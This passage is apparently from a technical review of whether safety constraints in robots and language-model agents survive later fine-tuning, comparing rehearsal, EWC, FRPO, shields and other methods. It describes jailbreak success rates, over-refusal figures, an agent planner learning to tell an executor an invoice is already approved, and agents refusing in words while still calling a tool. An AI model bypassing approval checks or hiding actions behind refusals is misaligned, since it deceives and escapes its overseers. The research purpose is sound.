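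Two language reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They searched for text with an extreme reward, and using the best they found in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward also rules out this failure. The hospital robot earns at most 1 per delivery, so the problem would arise only through a fault, such as a scanner that counts one delivery thousands of times.

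The robot's ordinary error is small but systematic, and light tails don't help with it. The delivery reward is slightly too high precisely when the robot rushes past someone, so the error isn't independent of what the designer wants. Kwa and colleagues expect independence to fail in practice too.

### Which examples to rehearse

If engineers can keep only a small set of examples, they have to choose which ones. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for language models constrained to avoid harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples.

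In a first test they added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests or ordinary helpful answers. They then compared random safety examples with refusals of harmful requests spread evenly over categories of harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and an attack succeeds if a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training produces an unsafe answer:

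| Examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, spread refusals | Attacks that succeed, random | Attacks that succeed, spread refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and about 58% of attacks succeeded. Choosing the examples well helped most with around 150 of them, less than 1% of the training data. With 1,000, the difference this made was within the margin of error, and the number of examples mattered more than which ones were chosen.

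These numbers may not measure preservation, because the model appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training to forget. The added examples may instead have taught it to refuse. Pham and colleagues also tested models already trained to follow instructions, including Llama 3 Instruct. With 100 added examples, Llama 3 Instruct's harm score was 0.83 with random examples and 0.70 with spread refusals, so the choice of examples helped there too.

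As Pham and colleagues added more rehearsal examples, the gains in safety shrank and *over-refusal* rose noticeably. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. For "drive", the results suggest storing slow passes near many kinds of people, including children and wheelchair users. Too many slow examples might teach the robot to slow down for coat stands too. Storing fast passes by coat stands might prevent that, but Pham and colleagues leave mixtures of example types to future work.

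## Does protecting important weights preserve a constraint, or must the constraint be trained again?

A penalty on weight changes needs old data only once, to estimate which weights matter, whereas rehearsal needs stored examples throughout the new training. The best-known penalty of this type is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). Penalties on weight changes ranked below behaviour cloning in all three of Wołczyk and colleagues' tests.

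### How EWC measures importance

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss of the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. The stiffness $F_i$ is larger for weights that mattered more in the old task. When every spring was equally stiff, a network that classified handwritten digits couldn't learn the new task properly.

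The stiffness comes from the Fisher information. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition, which for a policy becomes

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{old}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the probabilities of actions, averaged over the states of the old task.

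Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on agents that learned ten Atari games in turn. They scaled each game's score so that human level was 1, and capped it there. Without EWC, the total across all ten games stayed below 1, because training on each new game erased what the agents had learned from the last. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though they scored less than ten networks each trained on a single game would have. The agents had no constraint to keep, so the experiment measured only how well EWC preserves task performance.

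### Why a constraint can look unimportant

Because importance is averaged over states, weights that matter only in rare states get little protection. Suppose one weight in "drive" affects the action in every state, while another affects it just as strongly but only during hard braking, which occurs in one state in a thousand. The braking weight's importance is then a thousand times smaller. Since the penalty grows with the square of the change, the braking weight can move $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as far for the same penalty.

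If the sample contains no braking, the weight's estimated importance is zero and fine-tuning can change it freely. Van de Ven found that estimating importance from 500 images gave nearly the same accuracy on an image test as using the full dataset (84.6% compared with 84.9%), and recommends a smaller sample over cruder shortcuts. That is good advice for average accuracy, but 500 random states would miss a one-in-a-thousand event 61% of the time.

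Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this overconfidence in their own method. They added noise to an Atari agent's weights only in directions that should have had no effect on its actions. The score fell as much as it did with the kind of noise EWC permits.

An engineer can correct for rarity by choosing the sample. If half of the states involve braking, the braking weight can move only 1.4 times as far as the everyday one. But a second problem remains, which affects common constraints too. For a choice between fast and slow, with probability $p$ of going fast, the Fisher information of the logit is

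$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

A skill that almost never rushes past people therefore gives little importance to the weights that prevent it from rushing.

In the earlier model, the logit for driving fast is $w_1 + b$ near people and $w_2 + b$ on ramps. If the robot encountered people and ramps equally often in the old training of "drive", rushed past 2% of people and took half of the ramps fast, the importance of $w_1$ is proportional to 0.02, that of $w_2$ to 0.25 and that of the shared weight $b$ to 0.27. The new task has only ramps, and training raises the logit there by 4.6. EWC penalizes changes to $b$ only slightly more than changes to $w_2$, so $b$ rises by 2.2, compared with 2.3 without EWC. The robot then rushes past 16% of people instead of 17%. A stronger penalty would lower this rate only by stopping the robot from learning to take ramps fast.

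EWC can do better against active removal. Suppose a weight affects only the trigger state, which is equally common in the old and new tasks. If $\Delta$ is the rise in the logit for rushing and $p_0$ the old probability, the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty balance when

$$A\,p(1-p) = \lambda\,p_0(1-p_0)\,\Delta$$

The share of trigger states appears on both sides and cancels, so their rarity doesn't matter here. While rushing is rare, the condition is roughly $Ae^{\Delta} = \lambda\Delta$, which has a solution only if $\lambda$ is at least 2.72 times $A$. With the hospital robot's advantage of 0.07, $\lambda$ must be at least about 0.19. An engineer who sets the penalty slightly too low could lose the constraint almost completely. If the skill starts by rushing past 0.1% of people, it ends at 0.2% with $\lambda = 0.2$ but at 98% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

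### Running robots with a speed limit

In the 2025 study where a HalfCheetah robot ignored a speed limit, Coursey and colleagues tested EWC alongside methods that include a safety cost. They also trained Ant, a four-legged robot. Both robots earned reward for distance, and the speed limit stayed the same throughout. Every million steps, the robot lost its front or back legs or got them back. Training lasted 8 million steps, with five random seeds per method.

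They compared three methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, includes the cost in every update but does nothing to protect old weights. The second method combined EWC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and rewarded only the task. It estimated importance from the last 20 episodes of each phase. The third, which they call Safe EWC, also subtracted five times the cost from the reward. These are the results for the undamaged robots:

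| Robot and method | Total cost | Reward forgotten | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CPO | 787 | 47% | 2,034 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26% | 4,690 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe EWC | 680 | 20% | 2,693 |
| Ant, CPO | 874 | 15% | 2,901 |
| Ant, PPO with EWC | 11,543 | −402% | 3,973 |
| Ant, Safe EWC | 323 | −507% | 2,881 |

Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next. The negative numbers mean that Ant's reward was higher when it returned to a condition than when it had left, because it was still learning to walk.

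Plain EWC never had the cost in its reward, so the study shows that EWC doesn't supply a constraint but leaves open whether it would lose one learned earlier. Safe EWC kept its cost low while the reward included the cost, but nobody then removed the cost from the reward to test whether the protected weights alone would keep behavior within the limit.

Low costs can also reflect poor performance. With its front leg missing, HalfCheetah had a cost of 17 under Safe EWC and 630 under CPO, but Coursey and colleagues note that the Safe EWC robot moved more slowly.

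*SafeAdapt* comes closer to the missing test because it measured whether safe behaviour survived training on a second task. In its two grid worlds, training with EWC could lose that behaviour, as unprotected training could. The paper's method preserved it by computing a safe region of weights in advance, but in larger grids that region seemed to leave less room for learning the new task. The method also doesn't yet cover continuous states such as a robot's speed.

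### Eight methods and a coffee mug

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to eight methods and added a robot arm. The arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with 2 million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands in the way, and safety is measured by how many degrees it tilts.

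Two of the added methods, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, adjust the weight of the cost during training. Another, Cost-Fisher EWC, leaves the cost out of the reward and uses it only to estimate importance. The averages over all tasks and five seeds are:

| Method | Cost in the training objective? | HalfCheetah cost | Ant cost | Arm cost | Arm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
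| PPO with EWC | no | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | no | 6,294 | 11,209 | 126,259 | 79% |
| CPO | yes | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | yes | 831 | 1,010 | 55,758 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | yes | 577 | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | yes | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

The eighth method replayed old experience. It had a low cost on HalfCheetah mainly because it learned little, and it ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

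On the running robots, every method with the cost in its objective had a far lower cost than the methods without it. Adding only EWC to PPO made little difference to the cost. The arm's costs are much less certain because they varied by more than their averages. Safe EWC adds both EWC and a cost term in the reward to PPO, but no version had the cost term without EWC, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The closest comparisons are PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, and Safe EWC lost less reward to forgetting than they did on HalfCheetah but slightly more on Ant.

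Cost-Fisher EWC divides each sample's contribution to the Fisher estimate by $1 + c$, where $c$ is the sample's cost, so weights behind unsafe actions can change more easily. But making these weights easier to change doesn't make an agent safer when its reward still favours speed. The formula also gives no extra weight to trigger states. For "drive", slowing down for a person and driving through an empty corridor both have zero cost, so the formula would weight them equally.

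How the cost enters the objective also matters. When Coursey and colleagues added the cost directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, the HalfCheetah results matched those of plain EWC to the last digit. The added term probably had no gradient, because a recorded cost comes from the environment, though Coursey and colleagues suggest that the term was too weak. Subtracting the cost from the reward does affect the policy, because it changes the advantages.

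Of the methods that included a cost in the objective, only CPO had a high success rate on the arm. Safe EWC used the same multiplier of 5 on every benchmark. A running robot over its speed limit therefore lost 5 points per step, while an arm that had knocked the mug flat lost 450. A smaller multiplier might have helped, but PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID adjust theirs automatically and also rarely succeeded.

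CPO's cost rose sharply both times the arm switched from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug hadn't changed. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as forgetting the constraint, but the arm may have reached positions where it had never learned to avoid the mug. Safe EWC showed no such spike, but its arm completed only 14% of its tasks, so it may have had fewer chances to hit the mug.

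### Language models that learned safety first

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran the test missing from the robot experiments, though on a language model with no planner or separate skills. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, half of them refusals of harmful requests. They then trained it on a new task with LoRA and measured how often it answered harmful requests unsafely.

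| Method | Uses safety examples in the new training? | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code | Score on the code task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| EWC | no | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5 |
| MagMax | no | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | no | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | yes | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | yes | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9 |
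| Refresh Learning | yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1 |

MagMax merges the models from the two stages. Learning without Forgetting keeps the network's last hidden layer close to the old model's on the new data, much as kickstarting does with action probabilities. A-GEM removes the part of an update that would increase the loss on stored safety examples. Dark Experience Replay adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2\big]$$

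where $z$ is the old model's output on a stored safety example $x$, before the softmax turns it into probabilities. Refresh Learning replays stored examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

EWC helped on all three tasks, but after the mathematics training the model still answered 45% of harmful requests unsafely. Harmful requests made up half of the safety data, so their rarity can't easily explain this. EWC lowered the mathematics score by only 1 point, so a stronger penalty might have helped there. On code, however, EWC had already cut the task score by more than half.

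Alssum and colleagues then made a tenth of the new data harmful, so that training worked against the refusals. They didn't test EWC in this setting. After the mathematics training, the rate of unsafe answers was 77% with ordinary fine-tuning, 17% with A-GEM and 2.3% with Dark Experience Replay. With Safe LoRA, which had looked very effective in its designers' own tests, the rate was between 24% and 72% across the three tasks.

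Learning without Forgetting stayed at 2.7% on mathematics. Its rates on all three tasks match, to the decimal, those without harmful data, so these figures call for some caution. Its rate on mathematics rose to 56% when a fifth of the data was harmful. Dark Experience Replay's rate rose only to 4.8%, even when 30% of the data was harmful.

It also needed few examples. When a tenth of the data was harmful, 50 stored examples held the rate to 3.5%, and 250 held it to 2.3%. However, the model refused 14% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

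### Paying for trigger states

The evidence favours training the constraint again over relying on protected weights. But a penalty for rushing applies only when the robot meets someone, so the engineer would have to add real or simulated encounters with people when training on night deliveries.

The robot may need to encounter trigger states often during training. In the earlier balance between drift and correction, with a drift of 0.0001 per update and a penalty of 0.2 for each violation, trigger states must make up 5% of the data to hold violations at 1%, and half of the data to hold them at 0.1%. A penalty ten times as large would hold violations at 0.1% with trigger states at 5% of the data, but a large penalty can also discourage the robot from doing its task.

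Training on stored outputs of the old skill can require much less data than correcting it with a reward. The correction from a reward shrinks with $p(1-p)$, so it is weakest when violations are rare. A penalty on the squared change in the logit doesn't weaken in this way. With a penalty strength of 1 and the same drift, stored trigger states making up just 0.1% of the data would limit the rise in the logit to 0.05, so the rate of rushing would increase from 0.1% to about 0.105%. This may help explain why 50 examples were so effective for Alssum and colleagues.

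Unlike stored outputs, a penalty for violating the constraint can also correct the old skill's mistakes, but the engineer needs a way to measure the robot's speed and its distance from people during training.

Training can also protect important weights while still using the constraint cost. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, which combines safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changes to important weights. In robot experiments, the method reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested.

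One practical advantage of EWC is that nobody has to list the trigger states. If the engineers have forgotten that "drive" learned to brake at the top of a staircase, they won't write a cost for that braking or store examples of it. EWC would still give it some protection if it occurred in the sample used to estimate the weights' importance.

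## What happens in language-model agents when planning and tool use are trained together?

A language-model *agent* can answer questions like the models in the previous sections, but it also acts by writing *tool calls*, which are structured commands that run a web search, edit a file or make a payment. The planner decides what to do next, and the skill writes and carries out the call. Suppose the hospital also has an agent that orders supplies, and its developers trained it to ask a staff member before paying an invoice. Asking first is its constraint, and any state in which a payment is due is a trigger state.

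### One network or several

In many agents, a single network writes both the plan $z$ and the call $a$. The policy gradient then contains

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$$

The agent's gradient has the same two parts as HiPPO's, one for planning and one for tool calls, but here both parts change the same weights. An engineer can leave out the tool-call part, but updates from the planning part still change the weights that produce the calls. Training the agent to plan better searches can therefore change how readily it pays an invoice.

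Other systems use a separate model for each role, so engineers can freeze some of them. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, which has four modules that all start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The planner picks a subgoal and a tool, the executor runs the tool, the verifier decides whether to continue, and the generator writes the answer. Only the planner learns, and every decision it makes in a run receives the same reward, 1 if another model judges the final answer correct and 0 if not. AgentFlow's average accuracy gains over the best comparison systems ranged from 4.1% on science questions to 14.9% on search tasks. *NEWTON* (2026), a system that plans the generation of physically realistic videos, trains its planner with the same algorithm, because a planner that learns from fixed examples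 never encounters its own mistakes.

Freezing an executor has the same limit as freezing a skill. If the ordering agent had a frozen executor that requests approval before paying, the planner could still learn to write commands that make the executor skip this request, for instance by stating that staff have already approved the invoice.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train both levels. Their main agent plans and delegates subtasks to a sub-agent that searches and reads web pages. The two are separate language models on separate servers, and no gradient passes between them. The planner's success still reaches the sub-agent through its reward,

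$$R_{\text{sub}} = w_1 r_{\text{format}} + w_2 r_{\text{main}} + w_3 r_{\text{expert}}$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ checks the form of the output, $r_{\text{main}}$ is 1 if the main agent's final answer is correct, and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is another model's rating of how well the sub-agent did its subtask. Output in an invalid format earns nothing.

Suppose a sub-agent pays the hospital's invoices, and paying without asking staff first raises the chance of a correctly completed order from 80% to 90%. With $w_2 = 0.5$, not asking adds 0.05 to its expected reward. If $w_3 = 0.2$, asking earns more reward only if the expert rating falls by more than 0.25 for each unapproved payment. A rating based only on the quality of the work might not fall at all.

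Both systems use forms of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. They also divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, which can speed up active removal. Suppose the hospital robot passes a person in eight attempts, rushing once for a reward of 0.87 and slowing down seven times for 0.80. The rushed attempt's reward is 0.06 above the average, but after the division its advantage is 2.6, and it would still be 2.6 if rushing saved a tenth as much time. In practice, other differences between the attempts usually increase the standard deviation and weaken this effect.

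Hong and colleagues report that, on three web-research benchmarks, training both the main agent and the sub-agent worked better than training the main agent with the sub-agent frozen. Neither their main results nor AgentFlow's include a safety measure, so they don't show whether joint training weakens a constraint.

### Task training after safety training

A direct test of a constraint before and after task training comes from an agent with a single network. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots. It first imitated 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 of tasks completed safely despite a hazard such as a fake website, and 81 refusals. It then practised ordinary tasks by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing them:

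| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Imitation of ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Imitation of all three kinds of example | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The last stage improved task completion and lowered attack avoidance by only 2 points. Because the practice tasks had no added hazards, this is mainly a test of passive drift. The stage also used on-policy learning with a very small step size, which should limit drift. Attack avoidance is an imperfect measure because an agent that fails by accident also avoids the attack. Without the 81 refusals, attack avoidance after imitation was only 13%, so the agent probably kept mostly a readiness to stop. It's less clear how well it kept its ability to work around a hazard.

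*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested later training that pushes agents harder towards action. The agents were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, each a single network that both plans and writes tool calls. They were tested on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a medicine but doesn't give the new amount. A careful agent would check the records or ask. Before the study's training, the Qwen agent guessed a dose and entered it.

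A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. The developers of all four models had already given them safety training, but the models scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them first on safety and then on helpfulness. Both stages used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. DPO also discourages the model from moving far from its state at the start of each stage. All training used LoRA adapters.

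The share of the safety gain that survived is

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where $S$ stands for safety training and $H$ for helpfulness training. If a model scored 2.5 after safety training alone and 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, a share of 84% would mean a score of 2.34 after both. The results for two strengths of the anchor were:

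| Model | Weaker anchor ($\beta = 0.05$) | Stronger anchor ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the averages are 79–90% and 76–94%, and the figure above 100% is probably noise. When the order was reversed, safety training left only 11% and 4% of the earlier gain in helpfulness. The anchor can't explain the difference between the two orders, because it was equally strong in both stages.

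This result looks very different from those in chat, where Hsu and colleagues found that training on ordinary instructions was enough to weaken refusals. One difference is that refusing a harmful request conflicts directly with being helpful, while asking for a missing dose often doesn't, and checking the records before acting can earn full marks for both safety and helpfulness. Plaut suggests that the safety-trained models may already have been close to a local optimum for helpfulness. He also cites studies of agents in which later training for helpfulness or capability weakened refusals of harmful requests, so moving from chat to tool use doesn't by itself protect a constraint.

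The way Plaut chose the training pairs may also have helped safety survive, and could explain part of the difference between the two orders. Plaut used a pair only if its two scores differed by at least 2 points. Acting directly but unsafely typically scores 3 for helpfulness, and offering the user clear options without acting scores 2, so helpfulness training would rarely compare them. For safety, the unsafe action typically scores 0 or 1 and offering options scores 3, so safety training would often compare them. A delivery reward has no such threshold, so even small gains count.

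Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study covers one training method, one benchmark and four fairly small models, and no agent had a separate planner or skill. Memory limits prevented Plaut from testing full training without LoRA, but a higher LoRA rank gave roughly the same results. Language models assigned the scores, although Plaut trained the agents on one judge's scores and tested them with another judge, which reduced the risk that they merely learned one judge's preferences.

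### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

An agent can write to the user and call a tool in the same turn, so the ordering agent might write that it can't pay without approval and still send the payment. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how often this happens by giving seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with it and a tool for fetching the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing.

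They then tested whether training one channel changes the other. Each model learned from 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples contained a tool call, and the harmful requests were different from those in the test:

| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call before training | Effect of training on written refusals |
|---|---|---|
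| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 61.5 points fewer |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 54.8 points fewer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 19.6 points fewer |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | fewer, but harmless requests with a call also fell from 100% to 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | broken output with repeated tool-call markers |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | stopped calling the tool for harmless requests |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | stopped calling the tool for harmless requests |

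The first three models still called the tool for 95% to 99% of harmless requests, so the refusal training carried over in them, though Llama-3.1-8B still called the tool for about half of the harmful requests. The other four results could reflect either learned refusal or general damage to tool use. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one random seed per model, and they call the experiment a pilot.

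The formula for passive drift explains why the effect can vary so much. Here its factor $K$ measures how far an update that makes a written refusal more likely also makes the tool call more likely. Learning to refuse in writing suppresses the call only if $K$ is negative, and training on written refusals does not determine its sign. Another experiment by Nawal and colleagues suggests that the sign does differ between models. They pushed the networks' internal activity along a direction associated with written refusal. Compared with a push in a random direction, this lowered the rate of tool calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo but raised it by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

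Later task training can further separate an agent's messages from its tool calls. If an order counts as complete once the payment goes through, training rewards the payment call regardless of the accompanying message. An engineer who reads only the messages might see the same polite refusals before and after training. Checking only the calls isn't enough either, because Mistral-7B rarely called the tool but gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to 59.5% of the requests. The tool in these tests only fetched pages, so a call did no direct damage, whereas a payment could.

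*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, an agent that can end a run by calling a refusal tool instead of another tool. It learns when to refuse by reinforcement learning from a judge model's comparisons of whole runs. On a test of malicious tasks, the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.18 to 0.09. The share of harmless tasks that Phi-4 refused fell from 43% to 19%, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The judge considered safety throughout this training, so these results don't show whether the refusals would persist if later training rewarded only task completion.

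### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

The developers who train a constraint often don't control what happens to the model afterwards. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the safety training itself. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), looks for a policy whose safety reward stays high even after the worst change that later training might make. If $\pi$ is the policy in safety training and $Q$ is any policy that later fine-tuning might produce from it, the objective is

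$$\max_\pi\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \rho$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the safety reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before safety training. The number $\rho$ limits how far later training can move the policy, measured by KL divergence. The minimum has an exact solution, so nobody has to run the later training. With a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ in place of the limit, the first term becomes

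$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

FRPO penalises rare bad answers much more than an average does. Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and one policy earns a reward of 0.90 on every answer, while a second earns 1 on 95% of answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95, but its FRPO value is only 0.58, compared with 0.90 for the first. The second policy already gives the unsafe answer 5% of the time, and a shift with a KL divergence of 2.3 would raise that to 89%. Later training can't amplify unsafe answers in this way if all of a policy's answers are equally safe.

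Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen chat models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or ordinary GRPO. The resulting models were similarly safe at first. After further training on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, although the FRPO Mistral model still became less safe during the mathematics training. Mistral scored 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO after that training, so the safety advantage didn't come from learning less.

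The clearest results are for mathematics, a task skill. Models trained on mathematics with either GRPO or FRPO scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. After training on code, the GRPO model fell to 42.3% and the best FRPO model to 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost the same. None of these experiments involved tool calls, so they don't show whether FRPO protects a constraint on actions.

FRPO assumes that later training stays within the limit $\rho$. Most of 48 fine-tuning runs with different settings moved the Mistral models by 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and models that moved more than 0.3 lost their general helpfulness. This supports the assumption when engineers stop training before the model breaks down. But those runs used ordinary instructions and mathematics, and long training on a reward that favours breaking the constraint might move the policy further while keeping it useful for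 its task.

The limit also applies to the average over prompts, so a large change in a rare trigger state may barely affect it. In the earlier example, where "drive" went from rushing past 0.1% of people to rushing past half of them, the KL divergence near people was 2.76. If people appear in 1% of states, the average is only about 0.03, close to the bottom of the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues observed. FRPO's objective covers such a change but gives it little weight because the state is rare. Half of the prompts in their safety training were harmful, and a designer who used FRPO on "drive" would similarly need to include many encounters with people. Even then, the method would not directly protect behavior in states that only a later planner reaches.

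## Which constraints survive because they are not learned?

An engineer can also write a constraint as fixed code outside the networks, so that changing their weights cannot change it. A simple example is a cap on the size of a learned correction. Other code limits the choices open to learning, replaces forbidden actions, or restricts each action according to how close the robot is to danger.

### Programs that leave some choices open

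In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1998) represent an agent's behaviour as a *hierarchical abstract machine*, a partial program with four kinds of state. An action state carries out an action, a call state starts another machine as a subroutine, a stop state returns to the calling machine, and a choice state offers several ways to continue. The agent learns only what to do in choice states.

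For the hospital robot, the program could order a speed of 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is within 2 metres and leave the choice of corridor open at each junction. The slow pass is then an action state, so it has no probability of rushing that a reward could raise. The robot learns a value $Q$ for each corridor and updates it at the next junction:

$$Q(s_c, m_c, a) \leftarrow Q(s_c, m_c, a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \beta_c V(s', m') - Q(s_c, m_c, a)\big]$$

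Here $s_c$ and $m_c$ are the states of the world and the program at the last choice, $r_c$ is the reward since then, $\beta_c$ is the discount for the elapsed time, and $V(s', m')$ is the value of the best option at the new choice. Ten seconds of slow driving lowers $r_c$ by 0.10. The robot may therefore learn to avoid busy corridors, but it can't learn to rush through them.

Parr and Russell prove that this method finds the best policy the program permits. In a simulated maze with about 3,600 states, it needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9 million. The experiment measured learning speed and included no safety constraint.

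The program controls only what the robot attempts. In the same maze, each move had a 20% chance of going off at a right angle, so a robot restricted to "right" and "down" would still sometimes move up. Parr and Russell also suggest that gradient methods could adjust the probabilities with which a program moves between its states. Training on the delivery reward could then change any constraint that depends on those probabilities.

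### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions. They compute it before training begins, from a coarse model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They treat safety as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whichever of those moves the environment makes.

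One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Because a shield can keep track of past events, it could also limit how long the hospital robot holds a fire door open. Freezing the skills can't impose that limit.

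A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. In a driving simulation, a shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, shielding prevented violations of two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance. These tests directly measured whether the constraints held, but none of the agents had a planner with separate skills.

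The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. If an observation contradicts the model, the shield counts the game as won and permits every action from then on. An engineer would probably want a robot on a hospital ward to stop instead.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* works with continuous quantities such as speed and distance. It is a number $h(x)$, computed from the robot's physical state $x$, that is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)a$ under action $a$, the action must satisfy

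$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)\,a\big) \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

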